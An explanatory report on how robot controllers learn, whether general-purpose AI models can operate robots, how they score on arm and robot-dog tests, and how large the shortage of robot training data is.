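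*A*(*τ*) = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*.

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the demonstration. The action expert learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from new noise and takes a few small steps in the direction it predicts. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so the model can learn two ways around an obstacle without averaging them.

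Imitation can also train a model to ignore its instructions. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of people clearing tables, dishes always go in one bin and trash in another, so a model can match the recordings perfectly by looking at the objects, without using the text. Ai and colleagues tested this by telling robots to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Earlier models did poorly, and π0.7 did much better. When told to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the recorded task, π0.7 succeeded only with the generated goal images.

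### How small errors add up

Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so recordings of their work rarely show how to recover from one, such as by picking up a dropped peeler. Black and colleagues gave this as a reason not to train their robot controller, π0, only on high-quality data. They trained it first on a broad mixture that included mistakes and recoveries, then on cleaner examples of efficient work.

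Without such examples, one small error can lead to many more. If the gripper closes a centimeter too far to the left, the camera image differs slightly from any in the recordings. That makes the next prediction less reliable, and the robot drifts further from what it has learned. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has *T* steps and the controller errs with probability *ε* at each step, as long as it remains in situations that the demonstrations cover. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step also goes wrong. An error at the first step then spoils *T* steps, an error at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is at most

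*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2.

With an error rate of 1%, a 25-step task has about 3 bad steps on average in this worst case, and a 50-step task has about 11. Doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the average number of bad steps. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.25 and 0.5.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy in which the controller attempts the task, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the controller retrains on the old and new data together. This teaches the controller what to do after its own mistakes. If the expert can recover from an error within a few steps, the expected total error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and his colleagues tested the method on a racing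 game and Super Mario Bros. With robots, a person usually watches and takes over by remote control when something is going wrong, and the recorded correction goes into the training data.

Long tasks require very high reliability, even if errors don't lead to further errors. The table shows the chance of finishing a task without any failure, assuming failures are independent and a single one ruins the task.

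| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A controller that succeeds 99% of the time at each step fails at almost two out of five 50-step tasks. Raising the success rate at each step to 99.9% means eliminating nine out of ten remaining errors.

Assuming that one failure ruins the whole task is too pessimistic for many chores, because a robot that misses a sleeve can usually reach for it again. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a robot that can't recover from failures completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, while one that recovers from half of them completes it 78% of the time. Recovery must already contribute a great deal to laundry-folding results. A five-minute attempt at 50 commands a second contains 15,000 commands, or 600 chunks of 25. To succeed 90% of the time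 without recovering from bad chunks, the controller could produce only about one bad chunk in 5,700. But trying again doesn't undo the damage when a robot drops an egg or cuts a pipe too short.

### Practice on real robots

People can correct a robot by taking over from it, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, note that this disrupts the task, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. They turned to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by attempting a task and learning from the results.

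Their version starts with a robot that has already learned a task from demonstrations. The robot makes many attempts, some with human corrections, and people mark each one as a success or a failure. A separate model then learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a large penalty for attempts that end in failure.

These estimates let a program judge individual movements within a long attempt. If the estimate falls from 200 remaining steps to 120 while the robot takes 50 steps, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the earlier estimate. If the estimate rises, something has probably gone wrong. The program labels each movement as positive or negative accordingly, and human corrections always count as positive. The controller then retrains on all the data, including the failures, with the labels in its prompt. Afterwards, the robot runs with the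 prompt set to "positive" so it reproduces its better behavior.

The method more than doubled successes per hour in two of the hardest tasks, folding button-up shirts and making double espressos, and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was a version of the same model that had learned each task from demonstrations but had not practiced it. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

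This is good evidence that practice can take a robot beyond its demonstrations, though Physical Intelligence ran the test itself and trained a separate specialist for each job. Some jobs also need a level of reliability that takes many halvings of the failure rate to reach. Going from 90% to 99.9% success takes nearly seven, and failures become harder to find with each one. At 99.9%, a robot that takes 200 seconds per espresso makes coffee for about 56 hours between failures. Learning from rare errors therefore takes many robots, a lot of time or a good simulation.

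Physical Intelligence has at least reduced the need for separate specialists. Ai and colleagues trained one model, π0.7, on the earlier specialists' good and bad attempts, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time, they prompt it for high speed, top quality and no mistakes. It made espresso about as well as the specialists and completed more boxes and difficult laundry items per hour. Without the labels or without the recorded attempts, it did clearly worse.

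### Folding shirts with a different arm

Changing hardware would be expensive if a controller needed new demonstrations for every type of robot. To test whether π0.7 could do without them, Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a pair of industrial UR5e arms. Most of the company's folding data came from small, light arms, and none came from the UR5e. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge.

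Controlled by π0.7, the robot succeeded in folding a shirt 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, then controlled the same arms remotely. Like π0.7, they had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, and they could not warm up. In three attempts each, they succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, they scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

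On the small robots, operators often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. π0.7 instead lowered the industrial robot's gripper vertically, which suits that robot's longer arms. Copying the recorded motions would not have produced this change, which suggests that the model had learned something about folding that was not tied to one machine. If that holds more widely, companies could record skills on cheap, easy-to-operate arms and use them on expensive ones.

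The result has limits. The model had practiced other tasks on the UR5e, so only the combination of arm and task was new. Every shirt started out flat on the table. The operators were on their first few attempts and would probably have improved. With about 30 human trials, the true difference could easily be ten percentage points in either direction.

Success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues say they can't be certain what was new, because such a large dataset may contain similar skills under other names.

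π0.7 could not do longer unfamiliar tasks without help. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only the overall instruction, but it could when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The team then trained a model on the person's instructions to do the coaching, and the robot did roughly as well without the person. Teaching a task this way takes much less work than recording new movements, but it works only if the robot can already perform each step.

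### Adapting a model to a job

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence let outside developers use its latest models over the internet through an API. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), developers upload demonstrations from their own robots, and the company's computers fine-tune a model on them. The robots then send their camera images to the cloud and receive movement commands back. The developers review what went wrong and decide which demonstrations to record next.

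Early users have applied the models to machines as different as a wheel loader and a two-armed robot. Almond, which makes the two-armed robot, spent four days on this cycle and got a model that removes rough edges from the robot's own parts. Some users had trouble with their network connections, a more serious problem for a moving robot than for a chatbot.

Four days is a short time to teach a factory task, but Physical Intelligence did not publish a success rate for it. Weave Robotics, whose machines fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco, has given more detail about an earlier model, π0.6. Adding Weave's own data to the model's training cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times a remote operator had to step in, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

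## Could a general AI operate a robot the way a person does by remote control?

When one of Weave's laundry robots gets stuck, a person can take over by remote control. The robot's body is the same as before, and only the control has changed. The strongest argument for a short lag builds on this fact:

1. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours.
2. A general AI learns new tasks at least as well as a person does.
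3. Remote control needs only a computer connection, which brings in camera images and sends out commands.
4. A general AI could therefore learn to operate the same robot within hours, and do whatever a person can do with it.

If the argument is sound, general AI will be able to control robots skillfully almost as soon as it arrives. Patel put a version of the argument to Amodei as a question, and a reader of Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* made it more bluntly. The article expects powerful AI to help robotics by designing better training methods and simulations, but says slow experiments on real machines would hold this back. The reader asked why the AI wouldn't just pilot the robots, since people can use almost any remotely operated robot "after hours not years of practice". In the reader's view, an AI that couldn't match them would hardly deserve to be called an intelligence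 explosion.

Binder reaches the same conclusion without assuming that AI learns the way people do. Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, so it would need only a machine to operate.

### What people bring to the controls

There is good evidence that people quickly learn to operate a robot remotely. Harimus (2024), in *Common misconceptions about the complexity in robotics vs AI*, describes a cheap two-armed robot built for convenience stores. Its makers had removed many of its sensors, so the operator had to rely on camera images alone. Even so, someone who had never worn a virtual reality headset could do the store task within a couple of minutes without damaging the robot. Harimus, who works in robotics research,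 found the same task very hard to automate.

Harimus also explains that the novice does so well because a lifetime of handling objects lets them fill in the touch and weight that the headset doesn't convey. By the age of 20, a person has spent more than 100,000 waking hours seeing and moving. In their few minutes with the headset, the novice only has to learn how to apply that experience to a new machine.

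An AI doesn't start from nothing either, since it has trained on enormous amounts of text, images and often video. People disagree about whether that training can replace having a body. Harimus doubts that video alone would be enough for a robot with the abilities of a healthy adult, but might accept it for one that walks around a factory doing predefined tasks.

"Within hours" is also too optimistic for harder work. Even Physical Intelligence's experienced operators failed about one time in five when they first folded shirts with the industrial arms. An AI that only matched a novice would not be ready for a skilled trade.

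### Does desk work require motor skill?

Few remote jobs require a response within a fraction of a second, so Binder's claim that remote work already demands real-time control is questionable. An animator can stop and think between frames, and an engineer can leave a drawing half finished and return to it later. An AI company could therefore capture nearly all the profit in desk work without developing real-time control.

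AI seems to be acquiring office skills before the ability to operate robots. Binder noted in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. A month earlier, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the best model tested completed only 5.5% of simple kitchen tasks when it directed a simulated robot arm itself. This doesn't refute Binder, who doesn't think today's systems are close to general AI.

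The claim that a general AI learns as well as a person also goes beyond the definition of general AI. A company could automate desk work by training a model on vast numbers of examples, even if the model learned each new skill far less efficiently than a person. Amodei told Patel that models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone ever sees, and called the difference a puzzle. An AI that learned this way might do every office job and still need a lot of practice to operate a robot.

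### Planning without hands

Connecting a general-purpose model to a robot is the most direct way to test the argument. Early tests mostly left the movements to other software, so they measured the model's planning.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, October 2025) tested whether language models could handle the high-level control of a household robot. The lab used a wheeled robot built on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to search, navigate, recognize things and deal with people. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Because the robot had no fingers, the gap was due to perception and judgment, not dexterity.

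Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a model could help people work with robots. Eight employees with little robotics experience split into two teams of four, and each team tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, while the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The model helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The sample was tiny, with only two teams on a single day, but the experiment provided a baseline for later models.

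In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the programming tasks without human help. The model took under 10 minutes in total on four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the other team 361. The previous summer's model could not even connect to the robot on its own.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. After some practice, people operating the dog by remote control had nudged the ball back by watching where it rolled and correcting the next push. The people who tried to write a program for the task had also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

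### Current models at the controls of robot arms

Testing motor control is harder, because the model has to choose the movements. In most recent tests, the model specifies where the gripper should go, how it should be turned and how far it should open. Ordinary software then works out the joint angles. A person operating an arm remotely often has similar help but sends commands continuously. The model sends one command, then processes new images and reasons before sending the next.

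In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way in September. They ran each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks 50 times. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials, ahead of all 40 trained robot controllers on the public leaderboard. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the trained controllers.

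| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding what to do. On a task that involved solving an equation, it succeeded in 40% of trials, while none of the trained controllers ever succeeded. In a task based on the game of mahjong, it could pick out the correct tile but never completed the task, while the best trained controller succeeded 90% of the time. Astra had a slight advantage in these comparisons because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the other controllers did not have.

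Astra operated less safely than Harimus's novice. When Zhang and colleagues moved to real robot arms, they stopped after 33 trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the equipment.

Other teams had better results with real robots. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jia, Lin and colleagues let Astra write and run programs as well as issue commands. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of their tasks, which included folding a towel and throwing an object at a target. But an attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. *VIA* (2026) connected unmodified coding agents to robots. OpenAI's agent succeeded 38% of the time with the weakest model tested, 73% with a stronger one and 100% with Astra. The same model can score 22% or 100%, depending on the tasks and the interface.

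Measuring progress requires testing many models on the same real robot. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a two-armed robot in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. The six tasks included stacking bowls, putting a cap on a pen and storing three objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Models received credit for partial progress. In the safe task, each object placed inside earned 25%, and closing the lid earned the final 25%.

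Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 48.4% on average, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. For models released between July and October 2026, the record score doubled about every 54 days. That trend is based on only four months of data, and the score can double only once more before it nears the 100% maximum. The scores also reflect partial progress more than completed tasks. In the hardest task, standing two bottles upright, the models righted one bottle in 6 of 180 attempts and never righted both. Leet and colleagues note that the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach.

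Good models differed from bad ones in how they checked whether the robot was holding a bowl. The bowls were too wide to grip around the outside, so the robot had to pinch the thin rim. The gripper's reading was then almost the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The five stronger models usually checked by trying to lift the bowl, as a human operator would, and completed the task at least 70% of the time. The weaker models often misread the gripper and let go of bowls they already held, and none completed the task more than 25% of the time.

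Current models are too slow or too expensive for most work. The fastest set-up, a premium version of Astra, completed about 54 steps an hour, where a step might be putting one object in the safe. It cost $4.51 per step, or about $245 an hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $5.50 an hour but completed fewer than 15 steps in that time. But the best speed rose more than fourfold in under two months, and the lowest cost per step fell by a factor of six.

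### The last centimeter

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied why attempts fail. They collected Astra's attempts at 12 sets of manipulation tasks and paired each movement with Astra's own note on its purpose, such as closing the gripper on a cup. They then had Astra judge whether each movement had achieved its purpose. A model is a weak judge of its own work, but on a sample of 400 movements, Astra's verdicts matched human reviewers' first judgments about four times in five, and the reviewers accepted most of its other verdicts on a second look.

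Astra eventually recovered from 58% of its failed movements, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failure. This differs from controllers that learn by imitation, where one small error can lead to many more. Only 0.2% of Astra's failed movements involved an object, category or order that contradicted its stated purpose.

Astra tended to miss by a little. Three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too high or too far to one side and caught only an edge. Astra recovered from most failed grasps by trying again. But when it had to line up two parts precisely, as in plugging in a connector, it recovered from only about a third of its failures, and further attempts did not help much. It also sometimes carried on with a task after dropping the object.

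Experienced human operators make such mistakes too, but none of these studies had people operate the same arms, so they can't show how far Astra is from matching a human operator. They do support part of the remote-control argument, because a general-purpose model can now work out what an unfamiliar robot should do and correct many of its own mistakes, though it is weaker at precise placement.

### Three ways to learn the skill

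Amodei replied to Patel that models could acquire robot skills in any of three ways, and that it doesn't matter which. The tests provide some evidence on each.

A general AI could learn to operate robots by generalizing from other training. Amodei compares this with early language models, which generalized poorly when trained on a narrow collection of texts and much better when trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same as models practice many kinds of tasks, including video games and simulated robots. Ilie and colleagues report that Claude got better at working with the robot dog without a concerted effort to improve its robotics skills. Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is also encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues ruled out only special training for their own test, and OpenAI may have included robot data when it trained Astra.

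A model could also learn within its context, without any change to its parameters. In Amodei's example, a model sees a list of house sizes and prices, picks up the pattern and predicts the next price. With robots, the results are mixed. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example of each task before it started, its overall success rate fell. In *VIA*, a written list of example positions raised the success rate on simulated tasks from 62% to 76% for Claude's agent and from 68% to 74% for OpenAI's. Berman and colleagues found that newer Claude models were often no better than older ones on their first try at simple control problems, but improved much more on later tries.

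The remaining way is continual learning, in which the model keeps what it has learned after a session ends. This is closest to what people do. Physical Intelligence's operators would gain little from hundreds of hours of practice if they forgot everything each evening. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra began every trial with no memory of earlier ones. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a system called RoboICL that begins to address this by giving Astra demonstrations and a lasting record of its interactions. Amodei thinks continual learning may not be a barrier, because the other two ways could be enough.

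### When the robot can't wait

Speed is the most serious obstacle to a general AI simply taking a robot's controls. Harimus gives the example of someone bumping into you from behind while you stand in a cafeteria line with a tray. You have to notice, regain your balance and keep the tray level within a fraction of a second.

Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling the joints of a legged robot in real time requires about 83 commands a second. The models they tested could produce only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while the model worked, but a real robot can't be paused this way because gravity keeps acting on it.

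An arm bolted to a table can hold still between commands, which is a large part of why the arm tests were possible. But Gemini 4 Argon reasoned for so long that the robot's outstretched arms sometimes overheated, which ended the attempt. Many jobs also don't allow such pauses. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, Astra reached for an object on a moving conveyor belt and missed.

The first of two good replies to the speed objection is that the general AI doesn't have to produce every movement. It can direct a smaller, faster controller, as in the two-speed designs that Figure and Google DeepMind use. In Berman and colleagues' July tests, however, a trained arm controller usually did better alone than with a general-purpose model supervising it. The models helped overall only on tasks that the controller could not do by itself.

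Two months later, Astra was a much more useful supervisor. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested it on ten simulated dexterity tasks and scored each attempt out of 100, with credit for partial progress. Astra alone averaged 16.6, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 averaged 44.2. Together they averaged 61.6. For hanging up a mug, the scores were 4 for Astra, 62 for π0.5 and 82 for both together. The two studies used different tasks, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the newer model. Still, the results suggest that general intelligence and trained motor skill can complement each other.

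The second reply is that a general AI could make the fast controller itself. Berman and colleagues asked models to write programs that would then control robots without the models' help. Several Claude models wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, close to the limit of the test. Given four hours and a graphics processor, the models could also train a controller by reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview did this best, but no model got the simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor by any method. On simpler problems, nearly all the models did better by writing a program than by training a controller. Skilled human engineers have built controllers that let humanoids run and do backflips. A general AI could by definition do those engineers' remote work, so it should be able to build such controllers too.

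An AI also has an advantage over human operators, because a skill it learns once can be copied. If a job takes 10,000 hours of practice, 1,000 robots practicing at once could learn it in ten hours, provided they pooled everything they learned without loss. Every similar robot could then have the skill. Each copy would still have to adjust to its own robot, because arms sag and cameras shift, but that is much less work than learning the job.

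These replies make it likely that a general AI could control robots well, but they also weaken the claim that it would do so within hours. When the AI needs a fast controller for delicate or quick work, the delay depends on how much practice and data that controller requires. In the tests with π0.5, Astra could use a controller already trained on people's demonstrations, but nobody has recorded demonstrations for most physical jobs.

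## How large is the shortage of robot training data, and can it be closed?

Language models train on trillions of words that people had already put on the internet for their own reasons. Robots have no comparable source of data on how people handle objects, as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out. Text is also what a language model has to produce, whereas a robot controller has to produce movements. The ideal recording for training a controller therefore pairs what a robot sensed with what its motors did next. A video of a plumber tightening a nut shows the hands but not how hard they pushed.

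### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an article in Science Robotics, measures both kinds of data in time. Goldberg asks how long a person would need to read or view everything that trains a large model of text and images, and answers that it would take on the order of 100,000 years. The article gives the method in words. With round numbers, and for text alone, it works out like this:

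1. Suppose the training text contains 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At about 0.75 words per token, that is 11 trillion words.
2. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours.
3. A year has 8,766 hours, so reading day and night would take about 86,000 years. Images add to that.
4. The largest set of teleoperated robot data that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, so the gap is roughly 100,000 to one.

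Goldberg then remarks that, at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years. This assumes that collection never speeds up, which Goldberg doesn't believe, since the rest of the article is about how to speed it up. If the total amount of data doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years.

The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of movement, which could be wrong in either direction. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words on any number of subjects. An hour of folding towels contains 180,000 commands at 50 per second, most of them nearly identical to the one before, so the true gap might be larger. It might also be smaller, because a robot foundation model usually starts from a model that can already recognize a towel, and it doesn't need to learn many of the subjects that text covers. People also learn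 to handle objects from far less data. A 20-year-old's waking hours come to only 12 or 13 years of continuous recording. Goldberg's figure is therefore a poor guide to how much data a robot needs, although it does show how much more language models have had.

### How much data there is now

An estimate of one year of continuous recording was about right for teleoperated robot data. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 10,000 hours for Physical Intelligence's π0, recorded on the company's own robots. Open X-Embodiment, for years the standard public collection, pooled 60 datasets but totaled only 2,000 to 3,000 hours.

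Then companies began recording people. In November 2025, three months after Goldberg's article, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours and said the start-up was adding more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026 Generalist had over half a million hours for its next model, GEN-1. The electronics company Xiaomi described a set of over 100,000 hours in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Dyna Robotics (2026), the company with the towel-folding robots, passed a million hours in August, and in November *Gravis* (2026) reported about 370,000 hours from several sources.

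| Dataset or model | Hours | Years, day and night | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | 2,000–3,000 | 0.2–0.3 | Robots |
| π0 (2024) | over 10,000 | 1.1 | Teleoperated robots |
| GEN-0 (2025) | 270,000 | 31 | People with wearable devices |
| GEN-1 (2026) | over 500,000 | 57 | People with wearable devices |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) | over 100,000 | 11 | People with hand-held grippers |
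| DYNA-2 (2026) | over 1,000,000 | 114 | First-person video of people |
| *Gravis* (2026) | about 370,000 | 42 | 72% video of people, 22% hand-held grippers, 6% robots |

By Goldberg's measure, Dyna's collection shrinks the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 900. But hardly any of the new hours come from robots. GEN-1 and DYNA-2 used no robot data in pretraining, the broad first round of training that comes before practice on particular robots and jobs. The size of the shortage therefore depends on how well recordings of people can substitute for recordings of robots.

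### Where the data comes from

Teleoperation gives the most exact data, because the recording contains the commands that moved the robot. It also takes the most work. Ma and colleagues put even a low-cost station for two-armed teleoperation at about $20,000, and every recorded hour requires a trained operator's time. For the public dataset DROID, 50 people spent 12 months collecting 350 hours. A well-funded start-up could pay for a much larger dataset. If the operator and equipment cost $30 an hour, a million hours would cost $30 million.

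Varied data is harder to buy. A robot at a workstation can reach only what is in front of it, and its operators soon finish the scripted tasks. Generalist also says that operators move more slowly and less fluidly because they work with a delay, see poorly and can't feel force.

A cheaper method is to have a person hold the gripper, with no robot involved. The Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, is a hand-held gripper that records its own path while a camera films the scene. Xiaomi's collectors used such devices in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. Sorting and describing 100,000 hours of recordings by hand would have been impractical, so the company had an AI model write a description of each short clip, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. Generalist has a similar device, a pair of wearable pincers. The weakness of this method is that the human arm moving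 the gripper can bend and brace itself in ways that a robot arm can't. Xiaomi still needed a second round of training on about 10,000 hours of data, more than 7,200 of them from its own robots.

Video of bare hands is even cheaper. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but doubts that software will be able to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. Developers partly solve this problem with head-mounted cameras and hand-tracking software. The largest public set of this kind that Ma and colleagues list, Egocentric-100K, comes from 14,228 factory workers wearing camera glasses. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, describes an open design for a recording headset with parts that cost less than $200. The software estimates where the wrist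 is and whether the hand is closed, but not the forces involved, and the controller learns from those estimates as if they were robot commands. Ordinary web video is less useful because it often lacks a first-person view or an unbroken shot of the hands. *ZEGO* (2026) tries to solve this by filtering the video.

Ma and colleagues tested whether such video can replace robot data. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person video and another of the same design on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On real robots, the video-trained model's success rate was 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. These are relative increases, so a 40% success rate would rise to 61% in familiar conditions or 76% in unfamiliar ones. The researchers credit the variety of the video, which covered far more places, objects and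 actions than the robot data.

This result is striking because the robot data had exact movement labels, while the video had only estimates. In Figure's test in 30 homes, the company's controller also did far better after training on human behavior. But human video may help only above a minimum amount. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding it to an equal amount of robot data started to help only at about 1,000 hours. All of these systems still needed some robot data at the end of training to learn how their own arms move.

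The remaining physical source is robots already at work. Goldberg favors this one, and has a stake in it as a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. In four years they collected 22 years of data, or about 193,000 hours, from over 100 million parcels. The recordings cost little extra because customers pay for the sorting. However, they cover a narrow range of tasks, and a robot has to work well enough for customers to keep using it before it can collect much data. Ambi achieved this by combining learned software with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, and by having people help when a machine drops a parcel, which happens a few times an hour. Roboticists disagree about how much to rely on such engineering rather than on collecting more data, and The Robot Report describes the debate as heated.

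### Why contact is hard to simulate

A simulated robot needs no operator and can run faster than real time. NVIDIA generated 750,000 artificial demonstrations in 11 hours, as many as people would record in 6,500 hours. Adding them to real data improved the performance of its GR00T N1 model by 40%.

Simulated data would end the shortage if it were as good as real data, but a controller trained in simulation performs worse on a physical robot. This loss of performance, called the sim-to-real gap, is small enough for walking, flying and backflips that simulation works well for them. A walking robot touches little besides the ground, and its makers know the shape and material of its feet. If a foot slips a little, the next step can correct for it. Engineers can also vary the friction between simulation runs until the robot learns a gait that works on most floors.

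Manipulation depends much more on the exact forces. Take a robot that holds a glass between two fingers. The glass stays put only if each finger presses with a force of at least

*F* = *mg* / (2*μ*),

where *m* is the mass of the glass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. A glass of 0.4 kilograms needs 3.9 newtons per finger if *μ* is 0.5. If the glass is wet and *μ* is really 0.3, it needs 6.5 newtons. A controller that learned in simulation to press with 5 newtons will drop it, although nothing in the simulated images looked wrong. Squeezing everything harder is no solution for a robot that also has to pick up eggs.

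Contact also begins and ends abruptly. A plug that is half a millimeter off hits the rim of the socket instead of going in, and the forces on it change completely. Soft objects are also hard to simulate. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a simulator that represents a shirt as 1,000 points must track 3,000 coordinates as the cloth folds, stretches and rubs against itself.

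*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) measured how far simulators are from reality. It recorded about 1,560 physical trials, including bouncing balls, sliding cubes, fluttering fabrics and twisted foam, using a motion-capture system accurate to about a millimeter. It also measured the materials' friction and stiffness, then rebuilt 14 of the 22 types of experiment in three widely used simulators. None was accurate throughout, and the largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects. The simulations used the measured material properties but left other settings at their defaults, so an expert could probably get closer by tuning each scene. However, tuning takes time and requires results from the physical experiment to tune towards.

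An alternative to writing down the physics is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, usually as video. A robot can practice inside these predictions. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video. In principle, such a model could learn how dough behaves without anyone working out the equations, but current models are unreliable on much simpler physics. Wang and colleagues gave six video models the first frame of a scene with rigid objects and tracked the motion they generated. The motion could follow the right kind of equation with the wrong numbers. For instance, a ball might fall along a plausible curve but with the wrong strength of gravity. World models also have to learn from recordings, so they can extend a supply of data but not replace it.

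### What more data buys

In language modeling, error falls predictably as training data grows, and companies used such scaling laws to justify ever larger training runs. Generalist reports the same pattern for robots. The error *L* in predicting the next movement, after further training on a particular job, follows

*L*(*D*) = (*D*ᶜ / *D*)^*α*,

where *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*ᶜ and *α* are constants for that job. If *α* were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21%. The model also has to be big enough. Generalist's models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion went on learning.

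A lower prediction error is useful only if the robot then succeeds more often. Xiaomi tested this on four household tasks, in places and with objects new to its robots. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports success on unfamiliar tasks without any extra training. Dyna's technical report gives an average score over 14 tasks, keeping the final stage of robot training the same each time, as topicqueue explains.

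| Study | Hours of pretraining data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 0; 2,500; 10,000; 20,000 | 26%; 53%; 69%; 75% |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300; 1,200; 5,000; 30,000 | 17%; 23%; 27%; 44% |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000; 1,000,000 | 20%; 28%; 45%; 53% |

More data helped in all three studies, and none found a point where it stopped helping. The larger models in the *GE-Act 2.0* comparison also differed in the amount of computing used, but *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) held computing fixed and still found that success on real robots rose in step with the logarithm of the hours of data, from 200 to 3,000 hours.

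Dyna's score rose by 11 points on average for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, going from 53% to 100% would take roughly 20 billion hours of data, more than 20 times Goldberg's 100,000 years. Dyna's stated aim of 10 million hours would bring the score to about 64%.

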